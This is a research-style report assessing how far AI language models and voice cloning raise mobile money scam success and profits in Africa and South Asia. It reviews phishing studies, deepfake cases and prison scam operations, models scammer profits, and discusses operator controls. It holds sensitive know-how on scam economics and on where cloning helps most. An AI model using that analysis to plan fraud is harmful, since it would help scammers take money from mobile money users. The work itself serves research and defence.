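Most of these experiments measured clicks, but a mobile money theft doesn't need one, and on a basic phone there may be no link to open. The victim replies, reads out a code or approves a payment with a PIN, and each of these takes more trust than opening a web page. The Kenyan survey figures imply about one victim per 60 remembered scam attempts, or under 2%. Getting a click is much easier than completing a theft, so click rates of 10% or 54% don't show how many people would lose money.

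The messages also differ in length. The expert's email in the study by Heiding and colleagues was around 100 words long and had room for a job offer, a deadline and a signature. The Malawian scam texts averaged 18 words. That leaves less room for skilled writing, so the AI's advantage over a poor writer is probably smaller in a text message than in an email.

The sender may matter more than the wording. Bethany and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had entered data. On a scale from 1 to 5, the statement that the internal email address had influenced their trust averaged 4.77, compared with 3.43 for urgency. The impostors who save their own number in a shop's phone under the operator's name also exploit trust in the sender, and a language model can't save the number for them.

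The participants were mostly students, university staff and office workers in rich countries, and both large tests involved staff who regularly receive phishing training. Mobile money users may be less used to phishing tests but more used to scams, since 86% of those surveyed in Tanzania had encountered a scam within a year. It isn't obvious which group is easier to fool.

The emails were in English, except for some in the German test that were in the local language. A model that writes Chichewa less well than English would do worse against a Malawian writer than GPT-4 did against an American one. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are also old and much weaker than the best current ones, so these results may understate what AI can do now. But the story and the sender would still matter, and a stronger model can't do much about the sender.

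AI probably raises the payment rate slightly or not at all for a local scammer who sends short texts. The experiments neither show nor rule out a large increase for scammers who hold longer conversations or don't speak their targets' language.

### A trial among mobile money users

Researchers could answer much of this with a trial of consenting adults who use mobile money, starting in one country and one language. They would tell participants that some messages over the next two months might try to mislead them, but not when those messages would arrive.

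The trial needs a harmless request that works on a basic phone. At enrolment, researchers could give each participant a made-up four-digit code and tell them to protect it like a PIN because it unlocks a small airtime payment at the end. The test messages would ask for the code, and anyone who revealed it would count as having complied. The researchers would pay everyone anyway, so nobody would lose money, and staff would never ask for a real PIN. People would probably guard the code less carefully than their savings, so the compliance rate would not predict real thefts, but the comparison between groups would still be useful.

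One group would get messages written by native speakers who know what local scams look like. Another would get messages that a current model wrote from English instructions. A third would get messages from free translation software, to show how much more the model helps an outsider. Each set should have about 20 messages and cover the same situations, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually effective message. Native speakers would check every message for anything harmful, but they shouldn't correct the AI's language, because its mistakes are part of what the trial tests.

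Suppose 10% of people comply with the native speakers' messages and 15% with the AI's. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. The standard formula for comparing two shares gives the number of people per group:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875) + 0.842 × √(0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 686

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detecting a difference, and 0.125 is the average of the two rates. A study with two groups would need 1,372 people in total, and one with three groups would need 2,058.

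The real trial would have to be larger. With 20 messages per group, about 34 people would receive each one, and people who get the same message tend to respond alike. If their responses had a correlation of only 0.01, each group would need about 912 people, a third more. If one participant in five never saw the message, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,140 per group.

Low compliance would be a bigger problem. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.5%, also an increase of half, would take about 7,750 people in each group before any of these adjustments. The request therefore has to be easy enough that a fair number of people comply, even though this makes it less like a real theft.

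An independent ethics board in the country should approve the plan before anyone receives a message. In earlier studies, Czybik and colleagues didn't ask for consent, because the university's phishing exercises were compulsory, while Gressel and colleagues got consent for the chats but hid that one partner was an AI. Their ethics board approved the deception. The researchers also screened volunteers for severe distress, had staff review the chats twice a day, and afterwards let participants delete their data. A mobile money trial could copy most of these measures.

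The trial would need extra protections. Messages about sick children or relatives in trouble could cause panic, so the trial should leave them out, even though scammers use them. The researchers would need the operator's permission to impersonate it in any message. Family members often share a phone, so someone who never agreed to take part might read and answer a message.

Staff should debrief participants as soon as they reveal the code, in their own language, and by phone if they don't read easily. Participants who don't respond should get an explanation when the study ends. Staff should also warn everyone that a real scammer could pretend to be part of the study, and give them a number they can call to check.

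A follow-up trial could test conversations. The researchers would assign each person to a native speaker or a model before the first message, and the same speaker or model would handle all the replies. A supervisor would watch and could stop the chat. The researchers should count codes revealed per 100 people contacted, not per 100 who replied, because messages that draw more replies may also draw more from skeptical people. They should also record the minutes of human work each conversation took.

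If the model clearly beat the translation software but only matched the native speakers, it would mainly help outsiders. If it also beat the native speakers, experienced local scammers could benefit too.

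## Judging the evidence on cloned voices and faked video

AI can now copy an English speaker's voice well enough that most listeners mistake the copy for the real person. But none of the cases below confirms that a mobile money user lost money to a cloned voice. Most reported fakes in mobile money markets are videos in which a well-known person seems to recommend an investment or offer a bigger overdraft. The evidence of losses is thin, even for a Ugandan video that INTERPOL says cost victims more than $2 million.

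### How cloning works

A voice-cloning tool turns a recording of someone into a set of numbers that describe how that person sounds, then generates new speech to match. Some tools work from typed text, while others take another person's speech and change the voice but keep the words and timing.

The recording used to clone a voice can be short. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 cloning models that anyone can download. The clones got much closer to the real voice as the recording grew from a few seconds to about 8–12 seconds, and improved less after that. Other people talking in the background made every model's clones worse.

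Emotion is harder to copy. The clones' tone matched the feeling in the words less well for text from phone scams than for ordinary sentences. This is only a hint, because an AI model did the scoring and the test left out commercial tools, but the cloned voice of a son begging for hospital money might sound strangely calm.

Strong accents also cause problems for voice cloning. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 listeners thought the standard speakers' clones sounded more like the originals than the accented speakers' clones did. Cloning also made the accented speakers easier to understand, possibly because it removed some of the accent. A mother might notice that change in her son's voice, but the study couldn't test this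 because it excluded listeners from the accented speakers' own dialect region.

An ordinary phone line carries a narrower range of sound than a good recording. When Jin and colleagues simulated one, it distorted the clones more than the other kinds of compression they tried did. They measured the distortion with software, so we don't know what a listener would have noticed. The line would also distort the real person's voice, and it could hide a clone's flaws. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists audible breaths, pauses and the sharp consonants at the start and end of words among the clues that help people spot fakes, and some of these are hard to hear on a bad line.

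### Voices in Swahili, Yoruba, Bangla and other languages

A model that writes a language well can still speak it badly. In Yoruba, Hausa, Twi and Luganda, pitch can change the meaning of a word, and everyday spelling usually doesn't show it. Text-to-speech software has to infer the pitch from context, and an error can produce a different word. Swahili, Tagalog and standard Bangla don't use pitch this way.

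Thirty native speakers rated synthetic Bangla speech for *BanglaFake* (Fahad, Asif and Sikder, 2025). It averaged 3.40 for naturalness and 4.01 for clarity on what is normally a five-point scale, so it was easy to understand but didn't sound fully human. The ratings don't cover whether it sounded like a particular person, and newer tools may well do better.

The cloning tests in this section used English, Chinese and French, so they don't show how convincing a clone would be in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Twi, Luganda or Tagalog. A company's list of supported languages wouldn't show this either, because a voice listed as "Swahili" could be a natural Nairobi voice or a robotic one. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) created artificial voices with a popular commercial tool. Its accent menu had a single option called "African", which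 they considered too general to use.

A local scammer may not need software that generates speech in the local language. A Twi speaker, for example, can say the words with the right pitch and use software to change only the voice. This probably works in more languages than text-to-speech does, although software trained on little Twi could still distort some sounds. An outsider who doesn't speak Twi needs text-to-speech. Voice cloning may therefore help local scammers more than outsiders, whereas text models mainly help outsiders.

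### Whether listeners accept a clone

Researchers have asked listeners whether two recordings come from the same person, and whether a single recording is real or AI-generated. The first question is closer to the one people face on a scam call, because a father who picks up the phone wonders whether the caller is his daughter and may never think about AI.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings of each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners without telling them that some were AI-generated. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, tested 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. An early study, *Hello, It's Me* (2021), gives an idea of how much the technology has improved. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person" when they compared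 a real recording with each kind of clip.

| Study | Another real recording of the same person | A clone of that person | A different person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hello, It's Me*, 2021 | 70–91% | 4–19% | 0% |
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 (median listener) | 100% | 83% | 11% |
| Tang and Groh, 2026 | 69% | 59% | 26% |

The two recent studies differ less than they seem to. Tang and Groh took their recordings from different interviews and podcasts, and listeners often failed to match even two real clips of the same person. Listeners answered "same person" for a clone about 83% as often as for a real recording in one study and 86% as often in the other.

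The last column matters for uplift because a scammer without a clone can imitate the person or speak normally. Barrington and colleagues picked a similar-sounding stranger for each speaker, and Tang and Groh picked strangers of the same gender, age bracket and accent group. Acceptance was 72 percentage points higher for clones than for these strangers in the first study and 33 points higher in the second.

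Most of Tang and Groh's judgements came from people who couldn't name the speaker. A mother knows her son's voice far better, so she should reject more strangers, and perhaps more clones too. But knowing the speaker may not be enough. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which listeners who knew a university professor judged a clone of the professor's voice correctly only 37% of the time.

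People also struggle when researchers tell them to listen for AI. In a separate test by Barrington and colleagues, 300 listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. In an older test, *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people spotted 73% of fakes, with no difference between English and Chinese. Hearing examples of fakes first helped only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses but didn't make them better at telling AI voices from real ones.

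One experiment did use scam calls. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, had actors and AI voices read the same openings for bank, tax, lottery and prize scams. Only 37.5% of the answers were correct, and most listeners labelled six of the eight AI clips as human. But there were just 22 participants, and the 37.5% score doesn't fit well with the paper's finding that listeners had almost no ability to tell the two apart, which should have produced a score near 50%. Several of the researchers work in Lahore, but the team used American voices and wrote the scripts for Americans, so the study doesn't show how people in Pakistan would respond to a call in Urdu. The AI voices also didn't imitate anyone in particular, which makes the experiment more relevant to fake customer care than to fake relatives.

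### Cases from mobile money markets

Reports about faked voices and videos often mix up the claim that a recording is fake with the claim that somebody lost money because of it. The person in a video can settle the first claim by denying that the video is real, but establishing a loss requires a victim, a payment and preferably an investigation.

| Country and year | What the fake showed | Evidence that it was fake | Evidence of a loss | Grade |
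|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 2025 | Businessman Sudhir Ruparelia promoting an investment platform | Ruparelia denied it | INTERPOL reports over $2 million; news reports mention victims but give no amount | Warning |
| Uganda, 2026 | Ruparelia promoting another platform | Ruparelia denied it | None given | Warning |
| Kenya, 2025 | A TV journalist interviewing someone about an investment | Fact-checkers found the original interview | None given | Fake confirmed, loss not shown |
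| Kenya, 2026 | A Safaricom executive offering to double overdraft limits | Safaricom warned customers | None given | Warning |
| Nigeria | Bankers, a politician and the head of the World Trade Organization offering investments or gifts | They or their organisations denied it | None given | Warning |
| Tanzania | Businessman Mohammed Dewji promoting a digital coin | Dewji said his account had been hacked | People put $1.48 million into the coin | Alleged by the account's owner |
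| India, 2025 | Spiritual leader Sadhguru endorsing a trading platform | Police were investigating | One woman lost 37.5 million rupees, over $400,000 | Alleged by the victim |

The last two cases also have reported losses, but neither is a mobile money case. The Tanzanian money went into cryptocurrency, according to *Tanzanian Billionaire’s X Account Hacked in $1.48 Million Crypto Scam*. The scammers used Dewji's real account as well as faked videos, and followers might have trusted a plain text post from that account too. The Indian case comes from OECD's *Bengaluru Woman Defrauded of Rs 3.75 Crore by AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2025), an AI-written summary in an incident database. The reported loss is more than 20,000 times the median loss that IPA found among mobile money users in Bangladesh.

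The Nigerian entries come from Legit.ng's *Tony Elumelu Raises Alarm Over AI Scam Video*, and the second Ugandan one comes from Eagle Online's *IT IS A SCAM* (2026). These denials are good evidence that scammers keep making such videos, but we can't tell from them whether the videos work.

### The $2 million Ugandan video

According to INTERPOL, a faked video of a prominent Ugandan led to more than $2 million in losses "before authorities intervened". INTERPOL's footnote cites an article in the business magazine CEO East Africa with a headline about Ruparelia's warning.

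Watchdog Uganda (2025) covered the same warning, drawing on CEO East Africa's article. It reported that the scheme had fooled several people, with losses "yet to be fully quantified". Trumpet News' *Ugandan billionaire Sudhir Ruparelia targeted in AI-Generated fraud Scheme* (2025) mentions losses from earlier fakes of Ruparelia's voice but also gives no amount. Both describe an ongoing investigation.

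INTERPOL may have taken the $2 million figure from police or from a later version of the story. Unless it confirms this, the figure is unconfirmed, and the case belongs with the warnings. We also can't count the case as mobile money fraud, because neither Ugandan report explains how the victims paid. Even if the figure is right and all the money went through mobile money, it would be less than 2% of the estimated $106 million that Ugandan users lose to fraud in a year, based on IPA's survey.

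### Faked offers of loans and overdrafts

The Kenyan videos have a clearer link to mobile money, because some advertise bigger Fuliza overdrafts. *How AI Deepfakes Are Targeting Mobile Money Users* (Wakoba, 2026) reports a warning from Safaricom about videos in which one of its executives seems to offer a higher limit. *How to Avoid Fuliza Deepfake Scams* (Musoba, 2026) describes how such videos lead to copied web pages that ask for a small fee, a PIN or a code. Neither article identifies anyone who paid.

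Musoba also reports the most thoroughly checked Kenyan example. In 2025, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check examined a Facebook advertisement that promised KSh130,000 a week to people who put in KSh32,000, about $250. The advertisement used an altered version of an interview about politics. Africa Check found at least 12 active versions of the advertisement, with a combined total of more than 286,000 views. If one view in 10,000 had led to a payment of KSh32,000, the scammers would have made about $7,000, but the true rate could be much higher or zero.

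Scammers might attract nearly as many people with a logo and a photograph of the executive as with a faked video. Africa Check found Facebook pages that claimed to raise Fuliza limits, and Musoba doesn't say that these used AI. Facebook's owner, Meta, could compare the two kinds of fake from its records of fraudulent advertisements, by counting how many people clicked or sent a message for every thousand who saw each kind. The comparison doesn't apply to customers with basic phones, who can't view either.

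### Why distress calls worked before cloning

INTERPOL also says that criminals in Africa have used AI audio and video to impersonate family members, but it gives no example. The *International AI Safety Report* documents such calls elsewhere. It is harder to establish how much they add to mobile money fraud, because scammers were already posing as relatives in trouble without copying anyone's voice.

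The Tanzanian mother whose son had supposedly collapsed at school got a text message, so she had no voice to recognise. A caller can also pose as the boy's teacher or doctor, whom the mother may never have spoken to. A caller who poses as the son can blame a poor connection or an injury for sounding different, and frightened people may not listen closely.

The listening tests partly support this. Even with clear audio and no emergency, Tang and Groh's listeners accepted a different person as the same speaker 26% of the time. They also rejected 31% of the pairs that came from the same person. People are used to voices changing a bit from day to day, so a parent might not hang up because a caller sounds slightly wrong.

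A bad phone line could make the scam more successful while reducing how much voice cloning adds to it. Suppose that on a clear line, 60 parents out of 100 would believe a clone of their child's voice and 10 would believe a stranger posing as the child. On a bad line, 60 would still believe the clone, but 40 would now believe the stranger. The clone's advantage would fall from 50 parents to 20.

Voice cloning should help scammers more with parents who are already suspicious. If a father insists on speaking to his daughter, a scammer posing as her doctor might convince him with a clone of her voice. A clone might also help when the request is large enough to make him hesitate. So cloning might increase some victims' losses without adding many victims.

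Researchers could measure the difference with families who agree to take part. They would play relatives a harmless sentence over a real phone line, spoken by the family member, a clone of that person's voice, or a stranger of the same age and sex. The relatives would say who they thought was speaking. Repeating the test over a clear internet call would show how much the phone line affects their answers. The test wouldn't require a fake emergency, but without one it wouldn't measure the effect of panic.

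### Where a cloned voice should help most

The best-known losses involve people who can move a lot of money on someone else's instructions. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that scammers used a faked finance chief to take $25 million from the design firm Arup in 2024. Fortune's *Boards aren't ready for the AI age* (2026) describes an energy executive who sent $243,000 in 2019 after a call in the chief executive's voice, and a victim who sent nearly €1 million after scammers cloned the voice of Italy's defence minister. The $243,000 equals almost 13,000 median Kenyan losses, so a scammer can justify spending far more time on that one call.

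Mobile money has smaller versions of this arrangement, in which someone is used to moving another person's money when a familiar voice asks. The lawyer in Canada sent money to a tiler with instructions for passing it on. Shop owners may phone the employee who runs their cash agent business. Faking one of these calls takes too much preparation for a scammer to try it on thousands of random numbers.

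AI voices would help scammers make fake customer care calls by automating them or supplying a more suitable accent. Copying a real employee's voice would not help, because victims expect a stranger.

Scammers also call the real customer care line and pretend to be the customer. INTERPOL reports that attackers often hijack SIM cards by deceiving phone company staff in this way. The staff have usually never heard the customer before, so they can't tell whether the voice is the customer's. But they may notice when a man calls about an account in a woman's name. Software that makes a caller sound older, younger, male or female could hide that mismatch without a recording of the customer.

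Cloning could matter more where a computer checks the voice. A voice identity check turns the caller's speech into a set of numbers, compares it with a stored sample from the customer, and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. Tang and Groh argue that a bank's system would probably accept clones, including some that people would reject. They tested 11 speech models that make the same kind of comparison, but not a bank's system. When a model gave a clone and a real recording the same high similarity score, listeners were less likely to accept the clone than the real recording. Researchers, including Jin and colleagues, also use such scores to judge cloning tools, so a tool that improves on this measure may also get better at passing the check.

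An operator could add software that tries to detect AI speech. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on each cloning model's output. The typical error rate ranged from below 1% for the easiest model to detect to about 41% for the hardest, which is not much better than guessing. Even a 5% error rate would cause problems on a busy customer care line. If one call in 10,000 used a clone, the detector would flag about 500 real customers for every clone it caught.

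The damage a cloned voice can do depends on what the operator's voice check protects. If a matching voice is enough to reset a PIN, the scammer no longer has to trick the customer into revealing it. The cloned voice isn't enough if the operator also asks for something a recording can't provide, such as an identity document shown in person.

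## Calculating what AI changes in a scammer's costs and returns

In the example worked out below, a scammer who texts 1,000 people might make about $17. AI that cuts the time spent on replies by 80% raises this to about $27, while AI that doubles the share of repliers who pay raises it to about $62. Saving time is worth little where wages are low. Scammers also need SIM cards, information about victims and people to withdraw the money, and a language model can't supply any of these.

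### Who does the work

Much of the public evidence on how these groups operate comes from Kenyan prisons and from Mulot, a trading town on the border of Bomet and Narok counties. The sources are former scammers, anonymous informants and police, so some of the sums may be exaggerated.

The Star's *How inmates con you from prison* (2019) draws on interviews with five former convicts. One of them worked with two friends, calling people to say they had won a prize. Informers outside the prison supplied the targets. Accomplices waited near withdrawal shops and cash machines, kept Sh200 of every Sh1,000 they withdrew, and sent the rest to another phone line in the prison.

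Another former convict threatened to kill wealthy people while informers followed them and told him what they were wearing. Every morning a fellow inmate supplied him with ten registered SIM cards, at Sh300–500 each, and Sh3,000 of airtime, which he paid for in the evening. On a good day he made Sh36,000, about $350 at the time. If that was before costs, SIM cards and airtime took about a fifth and the people who withdrew the cash took another tenth. A chatbot would not have reduced any of these costs.

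Prisoners may also have to share the money with staff. *Inside the Kamiti Maximum Prison 'call center'* (Hassan, 2022) reports an informant's claim that each warder in one block of the Nairobi prison made about Sh5,000 a day. Nation's *Prisoners at Kamiti linked to kidnapping* reports that an older search found 406 phones and 1,085 SIM cards, about 2.7 per phone.

Some prisoners already have a cheap phone with a built-in voice changer that can make them sound like a man, a woman or a child, according to *The long arm of the prisoner* (Musomba and Dagori, 2022). AI voice software therefore helps scammers only to the extent that it improves on this phone, which can't copy a particular person's voice.

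Beginners in Mulot pay an average of Sh15,000 (about $115) to be trained as scammers, according to a phone company's report cited in Nation's *Mulot phone fraud cartel trains at a fee*. Recruits keep a percentage of what they steal. Their team leaders move the money to particular phone lines and bank accounts, and it is withdrawn through cash machines and cash agents, some of whom collude with the scammers.

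A beginner might ask a chatbot for advice instead, but part of what the fee buys may be access to the team leaders' accounts.

These groups also need information about people worth robbing. *SIM swap scammers' turn sleepy village into criminals haven* (Ongwae, 2026) reports that police seized 200 SIM cards and several cash agents' transaction registers in a 2019 raid on a Mulot group. It also describes a police officer who lost Sh597,100 in 2024 to scammers operating from Nairobi, though someone withdrew the money in Mulot in four transactions. A police crackdown has since scattered the Mulot groups across Kenya's major towns and cities, according to *Mulot SIM-Swap Fraudsters Relocate Operations from Bomet and Narok to Major Cities* (Olage, 2025).

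Scammers have to do some of the work in person. Kenyan detectives caught a SIM swapper in a Safaricom shop with a forged identity card and a fake police letter (Commsrisk's *Notorious Mobile Money SIM Swap Fraudster Arrested in the Act*). A theft of about $2,000 in Ghana depended on a phone company employee who changed the PINs of mobile money merchants (Commsrisk's *Ghana Police Arrests Three Mobile Money Fraudsters*).

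Somebody has to withdraw the stolen money. MyJoyOnline's *Mobile money merchants are driving fraud*, an opinion piece about Ghana, argues that all of it must pass through a registered merchant, but in Kenya the Mulot groups also use cash machines.

### The profit on 1,000 messages

Suppose a scammer texts a group of people, talks to those who reply, and pays money mules to pass on the takings. The profit is:

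profit = N·q·p·L·(1−s)·(1−b) − N·c − N·q·t·w − F

The first term is the money that reaches the scammer. The others are the cost of contacting people, the cost of the time spent on replies, and fixed costs. The "assumed" values below are only illustrative, and the last column replaces them with field figures where these exist.

| Input | Meaning | Assumed value | Evidence from the field | Value for the second calculation |
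|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | People contacted | 1,000 | 1,000 numbers, from Hassan's informant | 1,000 |
| q | Share who reply | 5% | None | 5% |
| p | Share of repliers who pay | 4% | None | 4% |
| L | Loss per payment | $40 | Kenyan victims' median loss of $19, or average of about $65 a year | $19 or $65 |
| s | Share paid to money mules | 30% | 10–20%, from The Star | 20% |
| b | Share blocked or recovered | 20% | None | 20% |
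| c | Cost per contact | $0.01 | None | $0.01 |
| t | Hours per reply | 0.25 | None | 0.25 |
| w | Hourly wage | $1 | About $0.60, estimated from Ugandan incomes | $0.60 |
| F | Fixed costs | $5 | $3–5 for a SIM card, from The Star | $5 |

With the assumed values, 50 people reply and two of them pay $40 each. The money mules keep 30% of the $80, and the operator blocks or recovers 20% of the rest, which leaves $44.80. The scammer spends $10 on messages, $12.50 on 12.5 hours of work and $5 on fixed costs, so the profit is $17.30. If only one person paid, the scammer would lose $5.10.

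Two payments per 1,000 messages is plausible but may be too high. Hassan's informant claimed that a message to 1,000 numbers always caught somebody. IPA's Tanzanian survey implies about 2.3 victims per 1,000 remembered attempts, and the true rate per message must be lower.

The loss per payment is also uncertain. The average matters more than the median because a few large payments can bring in much of the money. But the Kenyan average of $65 covers a whole year and includes repeat losses and losses to fake finance apps, so the average for a single payment is probably lower.

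Ghana's official figures give a much larger loss. Newscenta's *Mobile money fraud* reports GH¢26 million stolen in 2022 and 12,166 mobile money cases, or over $200 per case. The second calculation doesn't use this figure because those cases include accidental transfers that the recipient quickly cashed out, and because people are presumably more likely to report a large loss.

The wage estimate comes from IPA's Ugandan survey, in which the median loss of $22 was 23% of median monthly household income. That income was therefore about $96 a month, or $0.60 an hour if one person earned it all in 160 hours. A prisoner probably has fewer ways to earn money.

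| Situation | Assumed values | Field values, $19 loss | Field values, $65 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $17.30 | $1.82 | $60.70 |
| AI cuts the time per reply by 80% | $27.30 | $7.82 | $66.70 |
| AI doubles the share of repliers who pay | $62.10 | $26.14 | $143.90 |
| AI does both | $72.10 | $32.14 | $149.90 |
| No AI, operator stops 60% | −$5.10 | −$10.34 | $19.10 |
| AI does both, operator stops 60% | $27.30 | $7.82 | $66.70 |

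The last row matches the second because AI doubles the number of payments, while the operator halves the share of the money it lets through, from 80% to 40%.

### Why persuasion matters more than time

In all three columns, doubling the share of people who pay adds much more profit than cutting the time by 80%. AI can save at most what the scammer already spends on labour, which is $12.50 with the assumed values and $7.50 with the field values.

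With the assumed values, the share of repliers who pay only has to rise from 4% to 4.9% to add as much profit as the 80% cut in time. In the large American university test, GPT-4's emails got about an eighth more people to enter data than a professional's emails did, though the difference could have been due to chance. An improvement of that size would add $5.60 in this calculation. The $62.10 for a doubled payment rate is hypothetical, because no experiment has shown that AI can produce such a gain for a competent local scammer.

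The time saving matters more to people who could earn more elsewhere. Without AI, the scheme in the first column makes a profit only if the scammer's time is worth less than $2.38 an hour. If AI cuts the work per reply by 80%, the scheme stays profitable up to $11.92 an hour. A scammer whose time is worth $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use, would lose about $39 without AI and make about $16 with it.

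AI could therefore make small thefts worthwhile for better-paid outsiders. But the example assumes they can get local SIM cards and money mules as cheaply as a Kenyan can, which seems unlikely. Scam compounds that force people to work have less to gain from saving labour, because they pay their workers little or nothing.

The calculation could underestimate the value of time for a scammer who can't hire help. Suppose a prisoner works alone for 12.5 hours a day, just long enough to handle the replies to 1,000 messages. With AI, the prisoner could handle the replies to 5,000 in the same time. If fixed costs stay at $5 per 1,000 messages, the daily profit rises from $17.30 to $136.50, nearly eight times as much.

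The prisoner could also send 5,000 messages by hiring four helpers at $1 an hour, for a profit of $86.50. AI's advantage over hiring would then be $50 a day, and possibly more if the prisoner couldn't find four people to trust. Mulot's groups don't seem to have trouble finding workers, since recruits pay to join them.

### When cash-out limits growth

Sending five times as many messages produces ten payments a day instead of two, and the scammer needs a way to cash out all of them. If the scammer's money mules can handle only two payments a day, the scammer loses most of the gain.

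If AI doubles the share of repliers who pay, the scammer needs only 500 messages to get two payments. Profit rises from $17.30 to $28.55 because the scammer spends less on messages and replies, but it doesn't reach $62.10. Cutting the time per reply by 80% as well raises profit to $33.55. Two payments leave $44.80 after the mules' share and the operator's blocks, so profit couldn't exceed that even if AI eliminated every other cost.

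The scammer might attract more mules by offering them a larger share. If the mules took 50% instead of 30%, the profit with both AI gains would fall from $72.10 to $46.50. That is still well above $17.30, so paying mules more would reduce the benefit of AI but not remove it. More victims would also file more complaints about the same accounts, which could lead the operator to block those accounts sooner.

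With the assumed values, the operator has to stop about 51% of the money to make the scheme unprofitable for a scammer without AI, and about 84% for one with both AI gains. Stopping 69% would bring the AI-assisted scammer's profit back down to $17.30. Real scammers may give up before their profit reaches zero, since they also risk arrest and could switch to another kind of fraud.

### Microsoft's 50-fold claim

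Microsoft's annual security report (2025) claims that AI could increase the profitability of phishing "by up to 50 times". Microsoft's press release for African business leaders, *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025), repeats the claim. The number comes from Heiding and colleagues, who combined the click rates from their phishing test with assumptions about what would happen after the click.

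They assumed that each successful theft brings in $136, based on industry estimates. For the share of clicks that lead to a theft, they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. They allowed 30 minutes of human work per target for an expert and one minute for the fully automated AI, and subtracted what the scammer could have earned in an ordinary job.

The paper doesn't explain how it gets from these assumptions to 50. The closest match is the most favourable case, which combines the 7.9% conversion rate with Russian wages. In that case, the AI makes $338.60 an hour and the expert $6.10, a ratio of 56. In the paper's other five cases the expert loses money, so a ratio would not be meaningful.

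Microsoft's 50-fold profit claim almost certainly compares AI with the expert, because standard phishing loses money in all six cases. The expert's click rate matched the AI's, so the whole difference in profit comes from the assumed time and costs. A reader could easily think the claim compares AI with standard phishing, because Microsoft puts it just after saying that AI emails got 54% of people to click, compared with 12% for standard phishing.

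The table below changes one assumption at a time in the most favourable case.

| Assumption | AI's profit per hour | Expert's profit per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | $338.60 | $6.10 | 56 |
| 15 minutes of conversation with everyone who clicks | $32 | $3.70 | 9 |
| Expert's 30 minutes cover an email sent to 25 people | $339 | $285 | 1.2 |
| Each theft brings in $65 | $157 | $0.08 | About 2,000 |
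| Each theft brings in $19 | $40 | −$3.90 | None |

The second row matters most for mobile money, where scammers do much of the work after the victim replies. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high because they left out the time needed to turn a click into money.

The third row is closer to what happened in the experiment. The expert's single email went to the whole group, but the profit calculation counts 30 minutes for each recipient. A mobile money scammer can send the same false payment confirmation to thousands of customers, so 30 minutes per target is far too high an estimate for that kind of fraud.

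The ratio in the fourth row reaches 2,000 because the expert's profit has fallen almost to zero, not because AI becomes more useful when victims lose less. The AI's profit has also more than halved. Ratios are misleading in the mobile money example too. Saving 80% of the time and doubling the share who pay multiplies profit by 2.5 with a $65 loss and by 18 with a $19 loss, although the gain in dollars is much larger with the $65 loss.

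The AI's advantage also looks larger when profit is measured per hour rather than per target. In the most favourable case, the AI makes about $5.64 per target and the expert makes $3.08, so the AI is only 1.8 times as profitable. Those profits exclude the cost of building the AI tool, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at $16,120. With it included, their figures imply that the AI would become more profitable than the expert only after about 6,300 targets. A scammer who uses an ordinary chatbot avoids most of this cost but would have to do more of the work by hand.

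The hourly comparison also assumes that the scammer can cash out as fast as the AI finds victims. At one minute per target, the AI would produce about 20 thefts in an eight-hour day, worth roughly $2,800 in total. The model leaves out money mules and blocked accounts, and a scammer using the AI would need far more mules than the expert, who commits less than one theft a day.

For a 50-fold increase, the mobile money scammer in the first column would have to make $865 from 1,000 messages. Even if AI cut the work per reply by 80%, about 40 of the 50 people who replied would have to pay, instead of two. Alternatively, the scammer could send about 32,000 messages, but handling the replies would take 80 hours even with AI, and the mules would have to cash out 64 payments.

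## Choosing controls for operators and regulators

When AI helps scammers write more convincing lies, it mainly weakens controls that rely on a customer or a message filter to recognise a lie. Controls that check the SIM card, the receiving account or the timing of a withdrawal don't depend on how convincing the lie is, but they delay honest payments and can lock people out of their money. We can learn little about which controls work from two widely quoted successes: a 19% fall in fraud attempts in Tanzania and Safaricom's statement that AI prevents 94% of attempted fraud.

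CGAP's *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance* describes 56 anti-fraud measures, chosen from more than 120 because public sources contained evidence that they worked. The list is a useful source of ideas, but it can't show how often each measure works because it leaves out failures. It also doesn't include how much money or staff each measure needs.

### SIM registration

A scammer needs phone numbers that don't lead back to them. SIM registration ties each number to an identity document, so police can trace it and operators can limit how many numbers one person holds. Tanzania uses biometric checks and makes people wait 30 minutes before registering another SIM card, according to The Citizen's *New push for tighter SIM registration to curb cyber fraud*. In September 2026, a committee in the Rukwa region proposed raising the wait to 24 hours. Tanzania's regulator can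 also block the phone number, the handset and the national identity details behind a line used for fraud.

A longer wait between registrations might have limited the former Kenyan convict who got ten registered SIM cards every morning. With a 30-minute wait, one person could register ten cards in four and a half hours. With a 24-hour wait, one person would need more than a week, and getting ten cards in a day would take ten people.

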